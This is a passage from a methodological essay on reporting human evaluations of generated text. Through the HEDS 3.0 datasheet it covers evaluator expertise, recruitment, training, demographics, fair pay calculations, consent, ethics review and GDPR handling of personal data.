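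A follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), changed the order in which teachers rated the stories. One group rated the GPT-2 stories first, and three other teachers rated human and GPT-2 stories in a random mix. The teachers again preferred the human stories except on grammar. The order is therefore less likely to have caused the original result, but the teachers still saw both kinds of story.

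Both studies used a model whose stories often strayed from the prompt, a fault that careful readers can easily spot. The studies can't show how large an advantage teachers would have in judging today's models, whose mistakes may be harder to find.

The choice between experts and crowdworkers also depends on the quality being judged. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes a 2020 study in which crowdworkers struggled to judge whether a text was useful or repeated itself, but could judge other qualities if researchers interpreted the results carefully. It also cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. In another study it describes, linguists and crowdworkers agreed so little that some automatic metrics matched high-quality ratings better than the crowdworkers did.

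### Recruitment and screening

Recruitment affects who takes part, even before any screening. Under 3.2.3, researchers describe whether they used a mailing list, social media or posters, and whether a gatekeeper was involved. A gatekeeper controls access to possible evaluators. For example, a hospital manager might choose which nurses test a report-writing program. If the manager picks nurses who like new technology, the program may get better scores than it would from the whole ward.

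On crowdsourcing platforms, researchers can also filter workers by their record. Karpinska and colleagues had groups of workers selected with different filters rate the same human-written stories. Requiring an approval rate above 90%, with or without a minimum of 1,000 approved tasks, made no consistent difference. The workers' country mattered more than their record. Workers with the same record from countries where English is not the main language gave average scores of 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, lower than those of any group from English-speaking countries.

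Country is a poor substitute for a language test, since many fluent speakers live outside the chosen country and workers can hide their location. Filtering by country can also unintentionally change the mix of evaluators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that over 60% of US crowdworkers are women, while in most of the world the majority are men. Researchers who restrict a task to the United States to get fluent readers may therefore also get a higher proportion of women.

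Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task on three days, using the same filters but new workers each time, and got different results. Average relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 on the first day but was close to zero for all four qualities on the second.

Some workers can't have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The recorded times were too long because workers opened several tasks at once. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. On the second day, removing these workers raised the mean coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, twice the gap between the top two summarisers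 in the invented experiment. The choice of cutoff can therefore change a score by more than the difference between systems.

### Training and practice

Under question 3.2.4, training includes everything from an explanation on the first page to a practice session. Its effect probably depends on what evaluators learn and how long they spend on it.

Short training may not be enough. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported that *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested three ways of teaching crowdworkers to recognise machine-written text. None significantly improved the workers' ability, and agreement remained low. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of machine-written stories, used only crowdworkers who had passed a reading test and showed them two rated examples. The workers still disagreed widely, and the researchers regretted not giving them more detailed training.

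At the other extreme, Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training the people who read papers for their audit. The readers coded 10 papers, discussed their answers one-to-one with the lead authors, and then coded another five. A paper could describe both this programme and the two examples in *The Next Chapter* as "we trained our annotators". A useful answer gives the length of the training, the examples and feedback evaluators received, and any test they had to pass.

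Training can also raise agreement by teaching evaluators to copy the researchers' opinions. This is useful if the task has a fixed rule, such as counting factual errors, but it defeats the purpose if the researchers want to know which story people enjoy.

### Who counts as an expert

Under HEDS, meteorologists evaluating weather forecasts and nurses evaluating reports on intensive-care patients are domain experts. Less obvious cases are common. In Mei and colleagues' audit, half of the papers that described their evaluators reported using domain experts, but the papers' own authors chose that label.

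A student in the field may know enough to judge one criterion but not another. A graduate student in psychology could probably recognise a counselling reply that breaks professional guidelines, but may not know how a client would take it. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of tweets by young people involved in gangs in Chicago. Graduate students of social work, who had training for the task, and people with ties to the community could both reasonably tick "yes" for domain expertise, but the two groups labelled the tweets very differently.

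Native speakers can judge well whether a sentence sounds natural, but their fluency doesn't help them check a medical claim. For most systems, researchers should therefore answer "no" to the question on domain expertise if the evaluators' only qualification is being native speakers, and record that qualification separately. One exception is a program that translates poems into a Finnish dialect, because native speakers of that dialect are experts in what the program is meant to do.

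Authors who evaluate text for their own paper have a conflict of interest because they know which system is supposed to win, even though they may know more about the task than anyone else.

Expertise can make some judgments worse. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to wrongly report that a link between medical concepts was in a text, because they already knew the link was real. Similarly, a doctor who checks a summary against an article might overlook an added fact because it is true, while someone without medical training might notice that it isn't in the article.

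Calling someone an expert therefore makes little sense without saying what they are judging. HEDS allows only one answer on expertise for the whole experiment, even if evaluators rate both fluency and medical accuracy. It also has no option for a mixed group, such as two doctors and a student. In both cases, the evaluators' qualifications and numbers need to go under 3.2.5.

### Friends, colleagues and authors

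Evaluators who know the researchers may want to please them, or may have heard which system is theirs. They may also take more care than strangers. Karpinska and colleagues found three teachers through their own contacts, then repeated the experiment with three certified teachers hired on Upwork. The second group also preferred the human stories on coherence, relevance and likability, and agreed with one another more than the first group did. The repeat is a useful check but a weak test of favouritism, because the researchers weren't promoting the GPT-2 stories.

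The risk of bias is greater when researchers judge their own systems. Hiding the systems' names helps, but researchers may still recognise their own system's output, for example from a phrase it often uses. An outside evaluator can repeat some of the judgments to check for bias.

The HEDS questions don't separate all of these cases. Question 3.2.2.4 covers only "the researchers running the experiment". If a co-author built one of the summarisers and rated the summaries but didn't help run the evaluation, the group could answer "no". It would answer "yes" to 3.2.2.3, on previous acquaintance, but so would a group that hired a former student with no connection to the work. Researchers should describe any link between evaluators and systems in one of the text boxes.

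### Evaluators who use language models

Crowdworkers can now ask a language model to do the task for them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers, 44 said they had seen answers written by a language model. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

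The 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers. It may be too low because some use goes undetected, or too high because researchers who had seen the problem were more likely to respond. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of workers. A 2023 study estimated that 30–40% relied on language models to produce text, and in a 2025 study, 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions.

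All these figures concern writing and may not apply to ratings. Copying a story into a chatbot to get a score may take more effort than clicking on a number, but misuse would also be harder to detect. The signs most often mentioned by researchers who had noticed misuse were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of the 44. A rating has no writing style, so only speed could reveal misuse, and a person who clicks at random may also work fast.

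A datasheet that lists "three human evaluators" would be wrong if one of them copied a chatbot's scores. The error would be especially serious in a study that tests an LLM judge against people, since the judge might agree with the "human" ratings only because another model produced them.

HEDS 3.0 has no question about evaluators' use of language models. Researchers can use the text box on quality checks (3.3.3.2) to record whether they allowed language models, what they told evaluators, how they looked for misuse and how many ratings they removed. Because detection is unreliable, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest comparing the results before and after removing suspicious answers. They also suggest supervised or laboratory studies when a human answer is essential. Some researchers avoid crowdworkers by using experts or by judging the outputs themselves, but judging the outputs themselves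 brings back the conflict of interest.

### CrowdWorkSheets

Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets, a set of 25 questions, to document how crowdworkers annotate datasets. The questions cover the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of the results, and the dataset's release and maintenance. Díaz and colleagues argue that annotators are not interchangeable, so researchers should explain why they chose their annotators as well as how they found them.

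Several of the questions have no equivalent in HEDS:

- Which parts of the task are subjective, and what do the researchers assume about the annotators?
- How did the researchers check that people understood the instructions?
- Did they seek out certain perspectives or screen others out?
- Does the group include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?
- Did the researchers look for patterns in the annotators' disagreements?

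CrowdWorkSheets has no direct question about the number of annotators, their training or their links to the researchers. A study of offensive chatbot replies could use HEDS to record the experiment and add CrowdWorkSheets' questions on annotators' perspectives.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets by how toxic they are. The researchers choose people who have experienced online harassment, aim for a balance of genders and make sure that at least 10% are over 65. They also exclude anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic, to keep out people who take part in hateful communities. This removes careless workers, but also people who honestly disagree with the researchers about those tweets. The remaining annotators will then appear to agree more than a wider group would, though readers can at least see this from the completed form.

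### Which demographic details to report

The case for reporting evaluators' demographics rests on evidence that people's backgrounds affect their judgments. Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected about 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. They found that background influenced judgments, including how offensive people thought a comment was. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite this result and a 2024 study in which social and political attitudes affected what people labelled as sexist. The effects vary between studies, and some researchers have found no relevant link with background. The effects seem strongest when a text is about the evaluator's own group, for example when gay evaluators judge homophobic comments.

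Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective or socially sensitive language report relevant characteristics of the annotators, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Readers could then notice, for instance, that only men had judged whether a chatbot's replies were sexist. A researcher who reports only what seems relevant may leave out a characteristic that later turns out to matter.

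On the opposing view, researchers should report a characteristic only if it bears on the claim. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves partly accept this, warning against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe. Díaz and colleagues add that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. Someone who has moderated an online forum may know more about harassment than another person of the same age and gender.

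Much of the dispute is about what "subjective" means. By the HEDS definition, even an ordinary fluency rating is subjective, so a rule that covered every subjective judgment would require recording the political views of people who rate the grammar of weather forecasts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues mean a narrower group, such as judgments of hate speech, bias and humour, but papers on summaries or stories can fall inside or outside that group.

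Demographic details also can't support much analysis in a small experiment. Suppose that evaluators' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each of two groups, and that the groups really differ by 0.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 44 people in each group.

If the evaluators are two women and one man, readers can't tell whether a difference in ratings reflects gender or just the individuals. Demographic details could show whose views are missing, but they might also identify the evaluators.

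For most evaluations, it seems better to record only the evaluator characteristics that matter, provided that researchers consider the claim they are making and not just the task. If they claim that summaries contain few grammatical errors, the evaluators' language background matters. If they claim that people find replies comforting, the claim covers people of different ages and cultures, so those details matter even if the researchers expected no difference. Researchers who don't know which characteristics matter could run a study large enough to find out, instead of collecting a long list of details from three people.

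### Disagreement as information

Suppose ten people rate two condolence messages from 1 to 5. The first gets six 5s and four 1s, and the second gets six 3s and four 4s, so both have a mean of 3.4. Everyone found the second message acceptable, but the first comforted some people and upset others. If the four people it upset share a religion, their low ratings may be related to that religion, which researchers couldn't learn from the mean alone.

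For this reason, Díaz and colleagues advise researchers to treat disagreement as a possible signal. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, 2021) analyses how researchers merge several people's labels, and its evidence suggests that merging can favour the views of some individuals and groups over others. A majority vote on the first condolence message would record it simply as good.

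But people also disagree because they make mistakes or because the instructions are unclear, and Mei and colleagues point out that agreement scores mix these causes. Karpinska and colleagues tried to separate them by asking two of their teachers to discuss 60 of the pair's strongest disagreements about grammar, coherence and relevance. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases, one teacher contradicted their own earlier rating because of a simple lapse. Other disagreements arose because one teacher didn't know a fact the story relied on, or accepted slang as suitable for the prompt while the other marked it as bad grammar.

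After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories, and they disagreed on the rest because some were stricter than others. The researchers could have prevented the dispute over slang with a clearer definition of grammar. A discussion is less suitable for the condolence message, because the four people who found it upsetting might give in to the majority without feeling any differently. Researchers can instead publish the individual ratings, if they can do so without identifying anyone, or at least report how many people chose each score.

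## Pay, consent and ethical approval

Researchers should record how they treated evaluators because pay and working conditions may affect the ratings, and because readers need to judge whether the treatment was fair. These reasons can require different details. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), researchers told participants that bonuses would depend on the quality of their stories, but later gave everyone who finished the same $1 bonus. A datasheet for this study should record the promised bonus, because it could influence how participants wrote, and the actual bonus, because readers need it to judge fairness.

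### From a payment per item to an hourly rate

Readers can't judge a payment per item unless they know how long the item took. Suppose the summariser group recruits its three evaluators online and pays $0.12 per summary, so each earns $36 for 300 summaries. The group expects a rating to take 30 seconds, or 2.5 hours for all 300, which gives 36 / 2.5 = $14.40 an hour. In practice, the median evaluator takes 40 seconds per summary and the slowest takes 60. Each evaluator also spends half an hour on unpaid training, and the group rejects 30 of each person's ratings without paying for them.

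| Hourly rate | Median evaluator | Slowest evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Rating time only | $10.80 | $7.20 |
| With unpaid training | $9.39 | $6.55 |
| With unpaid training and rejected work | $8.45 | $5.89 |

Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) reports that many researchers at US universities pay crowdworkers less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The summariser group planned to pay almost twice the minimum, but its slowest evaluator earns less than the minimum even before counting training time and rejected work. To pay the median evaluator $15 an hour, including training time, the group would have to pay each person $57.50, or about 19 cents per summary.

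Prolific calculates a study's hourly rate from the median time participants took, so a few extreme times have little effect. But if everyone gets the same payment, people slower than the median earn less than that rate. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) warn that flat payments can be unfair for this reason. One possible remedy is a time limit. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues found that shorter viewing times reduced performance only slightly in an image-labelling experiment. A limit could reduce performance more when evaluators must read long texts carefully.

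A pilot study can reveal low pay before the main experiment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used the median time from a pilot to set payments equivalent to $15 an hour. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found only afterwards that its $0.30 payment for a task with a median time of 4.4 minutes came to about $4.09 an hour, and then doubled everyone's payment. Reports are most useful to readers when they give the payment, the median time and the pay benchmark together. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) reports a £6 payment and a median time of 28 minutes, or £12.86 an hour, and compares this rate with UK living wages.

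Crowdworkers also spend unpaid time between tasks. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a week and found that 33% of their time on the platform was unpaid. If the same share of the median summariser evaluator's time were unpaid, $10.80 an hour would fall to about $7.24. No single research group is responsible for all this lost time. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* lists the main sources of unpaid time as searching for tasks, doing work that is later rejected and starting tasks without submitting them.

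Screening also places a less visible burden on workers. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of at least 98%. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that Mechanical Turk workers need about 2.25 months of full-time, poorly paid work to qualify for better-paid tasks. Karpinska and colleagues found no consistent benefit from similar filters, so researchers may be adding to this burden for little gain.

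Researchers should also record what happened to people who failed a quality check. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports partial payment to some people who failed a check but worked in good faith. In an experiment that Belz and colleagues examined for ReproHum, people who failed an improvised check could not continue, but those running the experiment kept the work they had completed. Without information on payment, readers can't tell whether researchers used ratings they hadn't paid for.

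### Effects on the ratings

Payment per item rewards speed. At $0.12 per item, the worker in Karpinska and colleagues' study who typically submitted a rating every 13 seconds would earn about $33 an hour, three times as much as the median summariser evaluator. In their example, Díaz and colleagues set a rate of at least $25 an hour, partly to reduce the pressure to rush. They paid $6.25 for 40 tweets, designed the batch to take no more than 15 minutes, and checked the times during the job. A higher rate lets evaluators earn a decent wage while working carefully, but those who rush still earn more per hour.

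There is little direct evidence that better pay improves ratings. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports paying well and collecting good data for testing language understanding, but describes this as only weak evidence for paying well. Prolific tells researchers that fair pay improves data quality, but it has a commercial interest in the claim. A better test would randomly assign evaluators to different pay rates, keep everything else the same, and compare their agreement and accuracy.

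The case for fair pay doesn't currently depend on whether it produces better data. If a research group found that evaluators paid $4 an hour gave ratings as good as those from evaluators paid $15, it would still have to justify the lower pay.

### Which country's wage

Minimum wages usually apply to employees, so for one-off evaluators they are often a moral benchmark rather than a legal requirement. Researchers also have to choose which country's minimum wage to use. The code of ethics for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires at least the minimum wage in the country of the "data collector", a term that could mean either the researcher or the worker.

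Pay can vary widely depending on which country's minimum wage researchers use. *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017) proposed software that would look up the minimum wage where each worker lives, and put India's at $0.28 an hour. At that rate, the median summariser evaluator's 3 hours and 20 minutes would cost $0.93. At the US federal minimum, the same work would cost $24.17. Local rates reflect differences in living costs, but they also let researchers pay people very different amounts for identical work. Some people surveyed for the paper objected that pay should depend on performance, not location.

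ReproHum needed a consistent rule for paying evaluators because its laboratories were in Europe, North America and Asia. If the original researchers paid their evaluators, each laboratory uses a shared procedure to set a fair rate instead of copying the original one, which may have been too low.

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) describes a repeat evaluation run from Sheffield, for which the ReproHum team had set minimum pay of £12 an hour. Loakman and Lin call this the UK's National Living Wage, but £12 was the higher, voluntary rate recommended by the Living Wage Foundation in 2023–24. They estimated that the task would take 1.25 hours and gave each of three PhD students a £15 Amazon voucher. The evaluators confirmed the estimate afterwards. The payment allowed no extra time, so anyone who had needed 90 minutes would have earned £10 an hour.

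The ReproHum rule puts fairness ahead of exact repetition, so a repeat study may pay much more than the original. If pay affects ratings, this could help explain a difference in results, and readers would need both pay rates to consider that possibility. The pay step does not apply if the original evaluators were unpaid, which leaves a gap in the rule.

A pay benchmark is easier to choose than to justify, but naming it lets readers see how demanding it was. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports paying $12 an hour and notes that this is above the US federal minimum. The two raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) earned £9 an hour, which is Prolific's recommended rate but £3 less than the floor in Sheffield two years earlier.

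### Risks beyond pay

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, argue that researchers have often treated decent wages as the end of their responsibility to crowdworkers. They name five further risks:

- **Psychological harm.** Evaluators may have to read violent, hateful or sexual text. Annotators of broadcast news at one data organisation reported intense irritation and nightmares about their tasks.
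- **Exposure of sensitive information.** An opinion on whether a joke is offensive may reveal an evaluator's politics or background.
- **Inclusion of vulnerable people.** Researchers may unknowingly recruit children or people in severe financial need.
- **Loss of anonymity.** A platform's worker ID can sometimes lead to a person's real identity.
- **Addictive behaviour.** Points, targets and other game-like features may encourage people to keep working.

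The first risk is especially relevant to generated text. To test whether a chatbot avoids abuse, researchers may ask people to read hundreds of abusive replies. Reading insults all day could be distressing, even for someone who might hardly notice a single one. Researchers can warn evaluators in advance, limit the number of texts, let people skip items without losing pay and offer support afterwards. A datasheet should record these measures because skipped items also affect the results. If the people most upset by abusive texts leave them unrated, the remaining scores may make the system look less harmful than it is.

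Shmueli and colleagues also surveyed 6,776 papers published between 2015 and 2020 at the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences. They found 703 that used crowdworkers, most often for evaluation (43%). Only 122 of these papers (17%) discussed payment, and 14 (2%) mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board.

The count of papers that reported payment was generous because it included any that gave an amount per task or simply stated that wages were ethical. Many papers gave only the cost of the dataset. The share that reported payment rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020, still below the 29% that Mei and colleagues found in recent papers on longer texts. The two surveys used different samples, so the increase may not be a real trend.

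### When ethics review applies

An ethics board, usually called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that checks research plans for risks to participants. The US regulation, which Shmueli and colleagues call the Final Rule, applies to government-funded research, and nearly all US universities also use it for their other studies. The rule grew out of the 1978 Belmont Report, which set out three principles: respect people's choices, weigh benefits against risks, and share burdens and benefits fairly.

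Whether an evaluation needs ethical review depends on the definitions of "research" and "human subject". Research is a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which covers most academic evaluations. A human subject is a living person *about whom* the researcher obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses.

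The second definition is difficult to apply to evaluators. A fluency rating can be seen as information about the text, in which case the person who gives it isn't being studied. But a rating is also an opinion, and guidance from the University of Washington says that questions about what people think are usually about those people. Mechanical Turk also shows researchers how long each worker took. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that this is a grey area because the regulation was not written with crowdsourcing in mind.

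They say more firmly that research still needs ethical review when people are paid or when the researchers don't plan to publish. Anonymous responses don't automatically remove that need either, and worker IDs count as identifiable information. Most crowdsourced language tasks will probably qualify for an exemption, but the review board, not the researchers, has to grant it.

Shmueli and colleagues warn that treating every crowdworker as a human subject could discourage university research and put it at a disadvantage to industry, especially where ethics boards are slow. This is more cautious than the position *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) attributes to them, that crowdworkers should count as human participants.

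Institutions also interpret the rules differently. New York University's board told the *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* team that crowdsourced dataset work was exempt from its oversight, even though the team held worker IDs. Some other universities require an application for all crowdsourced research. The University of Michigan lets students seek approval later if they want to use data from a class assignment for research, while Winthrop University does not. Many countries have modelled their regulations on those of the US, but apply and enforce them differently. Researchers without ethics approval may therefore have ignored a requirement or had none to meet.

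### Informed consent

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves, its risks, how researchers will use their answers and whether they can stop. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), participants read about the study's purpose and how their data would be used, learned that they could leave at any point before the end, and ticked a box.

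The same study shows why consent and pay need separate answers. It had board approval and documented consent, but the company that recruited participants calculated a cost of €2.70 per completed survey. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been below the minimum wage in at least one of the three countries.

Researchers sometimes need to hide part of a study's purpose from evaluators. Karpinska and colleagues did not tell teachers that a machine had written some of the stories, because knowing this could have changed their ratings. Researchers studying CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, also hid their real aim, with their ethics board's approval. Afterwards they explained it, asked permission to use the data, and kept no data from anyone who refused. In such cases, a datasheet should state what evaluators weren't told and when they found out.

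Participants may never see the consent form that an ethics board approved. This happened by mistake in one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The researchers reported the mistake, and the board let them use the data. A datasheet that gives only the board's name would not distinguish this experiment from one in which everyone had read the form.

### What HEDS 3.0 records

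HEDS 3.0 has only one question on payment, and researchers answer it without entering an amount or a time. They would give the same answer whether they paid evaluators $2 or $50 an hour. Belz and Thomson also count vouchers as non-monetary compensation, so the Sheffield students' £15 vouchers would fall into the same category as course credits, despite their obvious monetary value.

In question 5.1, researchers name the committee that gave ethical approval or write "No ethical approval obtained". Belz and Thomson explain that research institutions normally require some form of approval for experiments with people, however harmless. The suggested answers suit institutions that review everything, but they don't distinguish between studies that a board exempted and studies whose researchers never contacted a board. Researchers can add an explanation in the text box, though nothing prompts them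 to.

The form has no question on hourly rates, consent, the right to withdraw or exposure to distressing text. The question on impact assessments could cover harm to evaluators, but only if a group had carried one out. Elsewhere, researchers describe training and excluded ratings, but they don't say whether they paid for either.

Other documents fill some of these gaps. The ACL checklist has questions on pay and consent, and CrowdWorkSheets has one on how much annotators earned and which pay standard the researchers considered. A short addition to HEDS could cover payment per person, the median and longest completion times, any unpaid work, how evaluators gave consent, and what the researchers did about upsetting material.

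### The MedFabric study

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, tested whether language models and people can spot medical answers in which a single detail is wrong. Three annotators with biomedical training, all based in the United States, examined 120 pairs of answers. The paper describes their treatment in unusual detail:

| Reported in the paper | Place on a HEDS 3.0 sheet |
|---|---|
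| $50 an hour, well above the local minimum wage | "Paid (monetary compensation)", with no place for the rate |
| Recruitment by cold email; nobody had to reply | Text box on recruitment |
| No time limit, and annotators could pause and resume | Question on timing |
| A call explained the task and the use of the results, and annotators gave consent during it | No question on consent; the explanation of the task could go under training |
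| No ethics review sought | "No ethical approval obtained" |
| Reasons for not seeking review | No question, but they could go in the same text box |

A HEDS sheet that used only the suggested answers would make this study look unfairly bad. Readers would see that the annotators were paid and that no committee had approved the work, but not the high rate, the call or the reasons. The paper itself does not report how many hours the annotators worked, whether the call was paid or whether they could withdraw after starting.

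Kwok and colleagues present the $50 rate as protection against financial coercion. Ethics boards often worry, by contrast, that high pay may persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Prolific notes that some universities therefore set a maximum hourly rate as well as a minimum. This is a minor concern here because the annotators read only text based on published medical abstracts.

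The decision not to seek review is harder to defend. Kwok and colleagues justify it by saying that they collected no personal data except to check the annotators' backgrounds, and then discarded it, that the material was already public, and that the task posed no risk. These are good grounds for an exemption, but by Shmueli and colleagues' account, a board should decide whether to grant one.

There is also reason to think the annotators were human subjects. Besides using their judgments to check the dataset, the study measured their performance and reports an accuracy score for each annotator as evidence of how hard the task is for experts. These scores are information about people as well as text. A board might still have exempted the study within days, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone was harmed.

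### Commercial data work

Much of the evidence on poor conditions comes from people who rate and label data for companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

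As on Mechanical Turk, the hourly wage leaves out unpaid time. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours, plus eight unpaid hours a week, would earn 435 / 37 = $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

Several findings are also relevant to the quality of the judgments. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey relied on workers' own accounts and did not measure their accuracy. People with complaints may also have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

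Commercial rating can closely resemble academic evaluation, since both involve reading a system's output and judging it against instructions, but the terms of employment differ more. Commercial raters may depend on one contractor for most of their income, so a lack of tasks can leave them unable to pay their rent. Only 23% of those surveyed had health insurance from their employer. The Sheffield students did a single task that took just over an hour. Their pay mattered, but nobody would expect the university to provide them with health insurance.

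An academic crowdsourcing study may last only ten minutes, but some of its evaluators earn their living from many such studies, so unpaid training or a rejected task affects them as it would a commercial rater. The work is even more like commercial rating when a university hires a company to find participants. The datasheet should then give both the amount each person received and the amount the researchers paid the company.

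### Whether disclosure raises pay

A group can accurately report that it pays $3 an hour and keep paying that rate. The more frequent mentions of payment in Shmueli and colleagues' survey don't show that anyone earned more. Disclosure could even keep pay low if researchers see that others pay the minimum and decide that this is enough.

A datasheet is most likely to help if it requires researchers to calculate the hourly rate before they recruit anyone, rather than just write "paid". The CAPTCHA researchers raised their payments after comparing them with actual completion times, though no form required them to. If they had run a small pilot and calculated the hourly rate from it, they could have paid properly from the start.

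Only someone with the power to refuse a study can enforce minimum pay. Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour, and an ethics board or a conference could set a higher floor. They would need the payment and completion times to check whether a study met it, so researchers have to disclose both, even if disclosure doesn't raise pay by itself. A reported rate can be wrong, especially if it relies on the researchers' own estimate of the time. Evaluators could confirm how long they took, as they did in Sheffield.

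## Personal data

Researchers usually need evaluators' names and email addresses, and sometimes their bank details, to pay and contact them. They may also hold consent forms, answers about age or native language, and a list showing who gave which rating. All of this is personal data under European law, and so is some of the text that evaluators read.

### What the law covers

Belz and Thomson base their questions about personal data on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes public facts. If one of the summariser group's 100 news articles is about a government minister, its summary contains personal data about that minister.

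A fluency rating is more clearly information about the evaluator under European law than under US ethics rules. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script relate to the examiner as well as the candidate. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that personal opinions are closely linked to the person who holds them. A rating of 4 reveals much less about the evaluator than a written comment does, but the same reasoning probably applies.

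| Term | Meaning | In the summariser experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Special category data (Article 9) | Data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation | A summary that mentions a minister's party or an athlete's injury |
| Pseudonymised data | Personal data that nobody can link to a person without extra information, which the researchers keep separately | Ratings labelled E1 to E3, with the names in another file |
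| Anonymous data | Information that does not relate to any identified or identifiable person | Each program's mean score |
| Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | A written assessment of the risks to people and the measures against them, which an organisation must complete in advance if the risk is likely to be high | Probably not required |

Organisations may not use special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9 of the GDPR includes ethnic origin in this category, but not age, gender or nationality.

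The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The summariser group has the list of names, so the coded ratings are personal data for the group. They may be anonymous for a laboratory that has no realistic way to get the list. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection regulators, explain that the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice but doesn't have to be zero.

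A group that shares coded ratings still has a duty to the evaluators. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that an organisation collecting personal data directly from people must tell them at the time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. A group that might share its ratings therefore needs to decide before the experiment whether to do so and with whom.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the definition has not changed. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so these changes were still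 proposals.

### Answering questions 5.2 to 5.4

In question 5.2, researchers state whether the outputs or responses contain personal data and, if so, explain how they handled it in accordance with the GDPR. They do the same for special category data in question 5.3. In question 5.4, they describe any impact assessment or state that they did not carry one out.

The summariser group would probably have to answer "yes" to both 5.2 and 5.3, because news summaries name people and mention their politics. A hospital that showed evaluators real patient letters would give the same two answers, though the risks are far greater. Researchers can record this difference only in the text boxes. Version 2.0 of the form, ReproGen's *Human Evaluation Datasheet*, included an instruction to describe the data, but version 3.0 does not, so a group can now explain its password policy without stating what data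 it collected.

If the summariser group worked at a European university, a useful answer to 5.2 might contain the following:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Data collected | 900 ratings under the codes E1 to E3; evaluators' names, email addresses and payment details; summaries that name people in the news |
| Legal basis | Research as part of the university's public task |
| Access | Two researchers could see the ratings, but only one of them and the finance office could see the names |
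| Retention | We deleted the list linking codes to names a month after payment; the finance office keeps payment records for six years |
| Release | Mean scores for each program; no individual ratings |

The legal basis is the ground in Article 6 of the GDPR that permits an organisation to use personal data. Consent is one of six grounds, and many public universities rely on their public task instead. An ethics board may require evaluators to agree to take part, but that agreement is therefore not always the legal basis for using their data. The deletion date also matters to evaluators, because once the group deletes the list of names, it can no longer find and remove one person's ratings on request.

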